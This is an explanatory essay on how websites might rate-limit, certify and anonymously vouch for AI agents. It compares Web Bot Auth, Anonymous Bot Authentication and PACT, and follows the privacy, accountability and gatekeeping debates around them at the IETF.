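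Rate limits are the most practical of the four for everyday services. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues recommend that services experiment with slowing agents without IDs instead of blocking them. A limit of ten requests a minute would barely affect Ana's agent as it looked for a meter, but would seriously hamper someone trying to flood the shop with thousands of fake orders. It would also hamper an archivist or researcher, who may have good reasons to make thousands of requests.

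To apply a rate limit, the shop has to tell visitors apart. It could count requests from each internet address, but an abuser can spread requests over many addresses, and honest users who share an address may use up each other's allowance. Counting by account or device is more accurate but brings back some of the tracking that may have led people to avoid identifiers. Rate limits also don't prevent a single fraudulent transfer, so a bank would still need stronger checks for large payments. And a shop can lower the limit until an agent can't complete a purchase. To prevent that, a regulator or a standard would have to set a minimum high enough for ordinary errands.

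## Can agents be vouched for without a central authority

Even a shop that doesn't block unknown agents will probably give faster service to agents that somebody has vouched for. If only large deployers can vouch, people who run their own agents will be worse off almost everywhere. Chan and colleagues hoped that free certification, modeled on Let's Encrypt, would give those people another way to get their agents vouched for.

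### The Let's Encrypt model

Before Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015, most website owners had to pay for a security certificate and install it by hand. Let's Encrypt made the process free and automatic. Software on the owner's server requests a certificate, Let's Encrypt replies with a random code, and the software puts the code at an agreed address on the site. Only someone who controls the site can do that, so nobody at Let's Encrypt has to review the application.

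A similar service could help Ana, the shopper with diabetes, if she ran an agent on her own computer. Her software would prove that she controls a web address, collect a certificate and show it to shops. Web Bot Auth signatures already come close to this. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) identifies an agent by the web address where it publishes its keys, and anyone with a web address can publish keys there.

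But a shop wouldn't learn much from this kind of certificate. Let's Encrypt confirms who controls a domain, and scammers control domains too. A Web Bot Auth signature has the same weakness, and Meunier and Major note that an agent can abandon one address and set up another. To certify that Ana's agent is safe, somebody would have to test it, and retest it whenever she connected a new tool. That takes money and judgement, and the tester would gain the power that Let's Encrypt avoids by checking automatically.

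Let's Encrypt certifies websites so that visitors can check them, whereas under agent certification visitors would prove themselves to websites. Let's Encrypt also depends on central authority, because its certificates work only while the makers of the main browsers accept them.

Having her own identifier would also make Ana easy to track, because only she would use it, whereas everyone who uses ChatGPT's agent shares OpenAI's signature. People who avoid deployers for privacy could be easier for shops to track than the deployers' customers are.

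### Public lists and a legal register

Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposes a simple format for lists of agents, a text file in which each line gives the web address of one agent's keys. Anyone can publish a list, perhaps of academic research agents, and a website can import several. An agent's operator can add a card with a contact address, the agent's purpose and the rate of requests to expect. Volunteers already maintain similar lists of internet addresses and unwanted crawlers.

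The format makes it easier for a site to stop relying on Cloudflare's own list. But operators write the cards themselves, so somebody still has to investigate the agents and remove the bad ones. Lists also suit search engines and large deployers better than private individuals, because no volunteer could check a million people like Ana.

AULA, a proposal from November 2026, instead uses a public registry tied to legal identity. This would serve the 2024 paper's investigative aims well, because a regulator could trace an agent to a person or company that a court can hold responsible. It would also give great power to whoever decides which proof of identity counts. Someone without accepted identity documents could be shut out, and a dissident might not dare to register. If the entries were open to everyone, shops could look Ana up by name.

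### Proving membership without giving a name

Anonymous credentials are meant to avoid this exposure. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a system in which parties called Anchors vouch for agents. A site learns which Anchor vouched for an agent but not which agent it is dealing with.

Ana's agent first registers with an Anchor, which checks it against a published policy. One Anchor might accept only registered companies, while another might accept anyone who pays $100. The Anchor then gives the agent a signed Endorsement.

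When the agent first visits a shop, it sends a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid Endorsement from that Anchor, rather than the Endorsement itself. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof includes a code tied to the shop's domain name and the current time period. If the agent comes back in the same period to ask for a second allowance, the code will be the same and the shop can refuse. The code is different at another shop, so the two shops can't use it to match their records.

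The shop then issues a Credential with a usage limit, and the agent presents it on later visits. The shop can see that the Credential is valid, but can't use it to link one visit to another or to the agent's registration. This holds even if the shop runs the Anchor itself. The shop can give customers of different Anchors different limits, but it has to treat all the customers of one Anchor alike.

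### Two thousand agents and one bad one

Suppose an Anchor vouches for 2,000 agents and a shop allows each of them 100 requests a day. Together they could send at most 200,000 requests a day, but on an ordinary day perhaps 150 of them send 20 each, for a total of 3,000. If the shop instead set a single daily limit of 5,000 for the whole group, one agent could use all of it before the others sent any requests. Individual limits would stop that agent after 100 requests.

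If each agent is limited to 100 requests a day, an operator who registers 50 agents can make 5,000. At $100 per registration, this would cost $5,000, which might deter a spammer but not a large data company. If registration is free and nobody checks who is applying, the limit achieves very little.

Now suppose one agent uses its 100 requests to try stolen passwords. The shop may notice 100 suspicious logins, but the Credentials don't show whether they came from one agent or a hundred. The shop can't audit the agent's earlier visits or block it, and the agent can get a new Credential the next day. The shop could cut everyone's allowance to ten requests, or it could refuse the Anchor and also lose 1,999 innocent agents. Complaining to the Anchor wouldn't help much, because the Anchor knows who its customers are but not which of them visited the shop.

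The shop can still use other clues, such as internet addresses. A purchase also comes with a card number and usually a delivery address. The loss is therefore greatest for spam, bulk copying and password guessing, which leave few other traces.

### Letting the device vouch

Limits work only if it is hard for an abuser to get new identities, so whoever does the vouching has to tie each identity to something scarce. Device makers can do this easily through device attestation, in which hardware built into a phone or computer proves which software the machine is running.

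Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, objects to two such systems. Google's Web Environment Integrity, abandoned in 2023, would have vouched for a visitor's browser, operating system and device. Whoever did the vouching would have decided which devices qualified, and sites could have refused any browser they disliked. Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, reveal much less. A device receives a limited batch of single-use tokens, and sites can't use them to link its visits. But the tokens are available only on devices whose manufacturer keeps overall control. Apple can't easily let others vouch for devices, because users' privacy depends on the voucher and the token issuer not sharing what they know with each other.

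Mozilla's objection is sound, though Mozilla has an interest in making it, since it competes with Apple and Google and doesn't control a major device platform. Apple's tokens do a lot to limit surveillance power, but they leave gatekeeping power with the manufacturer. If shops required the tokens, Ana couldn't use an agent on a computer she had built herself, however well the agent behaved.

### How PACT works

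PACT, short for Private Access Control Tokens, would accept other scarce things, such as a paid subscription, a verified phone number or an account in good standing. Mozilla announced it in June 2026 with Cloudflare and other web companies. The design came out of a workshop in May at Cloudflare's London office. Schlesinger (2026) reports that the group there decided that AI agents in browsers counted as user agents and so belonged in the plan. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, by Schlesinger of Google, Jackson of Mozilla and Meunier of Cloudflare (2026), gives a more technical version.

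Suppose Ana pays for a VPN, a service that hides her internet address. Many sites block VPN users because abusers use VPNs too. Under PACT, the VPN company could act as an Anchor and give her browser a few Endorsements. When she first visits a shop, her browser exchanges one for a Credential from the shop's Moderator, the party that manages its rate limit. The Moderator can be the shop itself or a service that many sites share. The Moderator learns only that one of the Anchors it trusts has vouched for her, not which one.

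The Credential holds a balance that the Moderator never sees. At each visit, Ana's browser or agent proves that the balance is high enough, and the Moderator returns an updated Credential. The Moderator can raise the balance after good behaviour or lower it after bad behaviour.

This improves on the outcome in the password example. If the shop spots the attack at the fifth attempt, the Moderator can refuse to return an updated Credential, which takes away the agent's other 95 requests without revealing to the Moderator which agent it was. The first version of Anonymous Bot Authentication, which Rescorla and Barnes published in April, used a fixed allowance. Their July version uses the same kind of adjustable Credential, but it still lists blocking an individual bot among the things the system can't do.

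But the Moderator has to act while the agent is still there. If a customer reports a fraudulent order a week later, the shop can't tell which Credential to withdraw. The agent may also hold other Endorsements. Schlesinger and colleagues calculate that an abuser with E Endorsements who can make X requests before losing a Credential can make X × E requests in total. With 20 Endorsements and five requests per Credential, the password thief is back to 100 attempts.

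### What investigators would lose

The regulator in the 2024 paper's scam example needed an identifier to trace the agent, and anonymous credentials don't provide one. If two victims report scam messages, the regulator can't use the credentials to tell whether the same agent sent both.

The regulator might not even learn that an agent was involved. PACT would let an agent carry its user's Credential, and Schlesinger and colleagues say the Moderator couldn't then distinguish the agent's requests from the user's own. This kind of anonymous credential therefore doesn't identify agents. Using separate Anchors for agents would make them recognisable, but sites could then discriminate against them as a group.

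PACT makes users answer for their agents, because an agent's bad behaviour lowers the balance in its user's Credential. This gives Ana a reason to choose her agent carefully. But the penalty is harsh if a malicious web page tricked the agent, especially if one Moderator covers many sites and she loses access to all of them.

How much this matters depends on what agents are doing. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) distinguishes large platforms, which can often accept being identified, from individuals and their assistants, who need anonymity. Chan and colleagues' idea of requiring identifiers only for high-stakes actions would fit this distinction. A laboratory could demand a name before selling dangerous chemicals, while a shop could sell Ana a glucose meter without asking what software she used. Mass scams are difficult to handle this way because each message looks like low-risk,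 everyday traffic.

### Why Cloudflare says to "pick two"

Cloudflare says a system for governing access can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three. The web is decentralised and anonymous by default, so a blocked visitor can return under a new identity. "Log in with" buttons make visitors accountable but reveal who they are. Cloudflare thinks that combining anonymity with accountability probably requires rules and someone to enforce them, and it knows of no widely deployed system in which the same party is both anonymous and accountable.

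This is a rule of thumb that Cloudflare doesn't prove. PACT partly avoids it by providing a weaker kind of accountability, in which abusers lose access but remain anonymous. That is enough to control traffic but not to compensate a fraud victim.

The X × E formula shows why decentralisation is still a problem. Suppose a shop allows 100 requests per Endorsement. If it trusts one Anchor that gives each customer one Endorsement, an abuser can make 100 requests. If it trusts 20 such Anchors, an abuser who signs up with all of them can make 2,000. Each new Anchor gives abusers another allowance, but it helps honest users only if it vouches for people the other Anchors missed.

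Hiding the Anchor adds to the pressure. A Moderator that can't see who vouched for a visitor has to give everyone the same starting allowance, and Mozilla expects that allowance to match the weakest Anchor. A cautious Moderator would therefore accept only a few strict Anchors, though it needs more than one to keep a visitor's Anchor hidden. Schlesinger and colleagues also suggest that browsers could hold back an Anchor's Endorsements until enough people have them. This protects privacy, since a member of a tiny group is easy to identify, but it puts new Anchors at a disadvantage and gives browser makers a say in who can vouch.

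Mozilla proposes letting Moderators measure how much abuse comes through each Anchor, using encrypted reports that reveal only totals. A small Anchor could then build a good record. Mozilla considers this measurement essential to keeping the system open, and warns that without it sites may choose Anchors so conservatively that they create a new form of gatekeeping. The July draft by Schlesinger and colleagues still has only a to-do note in its section on the measurement.

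### The debate at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has been arguing about these problems since before its Web Bot Auth working group existed. In *Web Bot Auth*, his slides for a July 2025 meeting in Madrid, Nottingham named two choke points to avoid. These were decisions about who gets access, a choke point the web already had, and "roots of identity", which would be a new one.

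The group's charter, published in IETF's *WG Action* (2025), commits it to "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks". The charter also excludes tracking or rating bots' reputations from the group's work. The IETF therefore won't decide which bots deserve trust, and sites will have to rely on their own judgement or on lists that others compile.

Twelve days after the charter announcement, objections dominated the group's meeting in Montréal. According to the IETF's minutes (2025), Eric Rescorla wanted to protect anonymous browsing by limiting heavy traffic instead of singling out particular bots. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a Consumer Reports bot that checks the prices a shop offers anonymous customers. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it different prices. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare conceded that the proposal had jumped to a solution, but said it was also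 meant to get bots fair access to the internet. Gillmor later said that if sites and bots kept trying to outwit each other anyway, the effort would only create a "fast lane for well-resourced providers". David Schinazi, one of the chairs, acknowledged that many people there disagreed with the charter.

*Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) describes a concern that a standard way to authenticate bots might lead to a web where every bot has to authenticate, which would make it harder to introduce new ones. Some people value bots as a check on powerful sites, but Nottingham notes that some bots also have disproportionate power over sites. Restricting bots could therefore either concentrate power or limit it.

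The IETF (2026) agenda for the working group's July 2026 meeting scheduled 40 minutes each for signatures and Anonymous Bot Authentication. The group had adopted the signature draft by 1 September, but it had planned to send a finished version for approval in April. It also planned to produce a document on operating practices by August 2026, which is meant to cover effects on the openness of the web, but IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page lists no draft for it. Anonymous Bot Authentication was still an individual proposal in July and, according to its draft, has not had significant security analysis. The MoLE draft behind PACT is also an individual proposal. MoLE has a mailing list but no working group, and the draft will expire on 7 January 2027 unless its authors renew it.

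### Who may vouch

Cryptography can prove that an Anchor vouched for Ana, but it can't settle whether the Anchor should have done so or which Anchors a shop should trust. This is the main point made by PACT's critic, and Cloudflare concedes much of it. A token that now means "solved a CAPTCHA" could later mean "has an Apple or Google account". The test Cloudflare proposes is whether anyone in the world can build their own device and browser and still use the web. It says "we should stop" if device attestation becomes the only workable signal, but it names nobody who could make sites stop.

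PACT's main remedy is to have many vouching parties. If one Anchor refuses Ana, she can try another. This works only if Moderators accept both, and Mozilla admits that Moderators covering many sites would risk centralisation similar to that among today's anti-abuse companies. It says that each site can choose its Moderator and each Moderator its Anchors, but accepts that this can't reverse the pressure towards centralisation that the web already faces. Schlesinger and colleagues attribute part of that pressure to the fact that a large Moderator sees more behaviour and an abuser has more to lose by losing its trust.

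Cloudflare would start with a big advantage, since so many websites already use it. A company in that position could become an Anchor, as Rescorla and Barnes suggest for large content networks. It could then turn an agent away at registration, and if its customers accepted no other Anchor, the agent would lose access to all their websites.

A right of appeal would help people whom an Anchor refuses, because the Anchor knows who they are and why it refused them. It would help less against a Moderator. If Ana's balance fell by mistake, the Moderator wouldn't know who she was, and even if she gave her name, it couldn't find the visits that had counted against her. Penalties that expire after a few days might protect her better, though they would also let abusers back in.

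The last remedy is not to penalise people for lacking a token. Mozilla says a visitor without an Endorsement could still earn a Credential by solving a CAPTCHA or opening an account, so nobody would be worse off than today. But it also says bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do, which gives sites a reason to stop accepting them. Meunier and Major argue that sites can learn nothing about a sender from a missing signature. That is reasonable while most requests are unsigned, but it would become less true as honest users adopted signatures or tokens. Both drafts let each site decide how to treat visitors without them, so any guarantee against penalties would have to come from a law or a contract with the Moderator.
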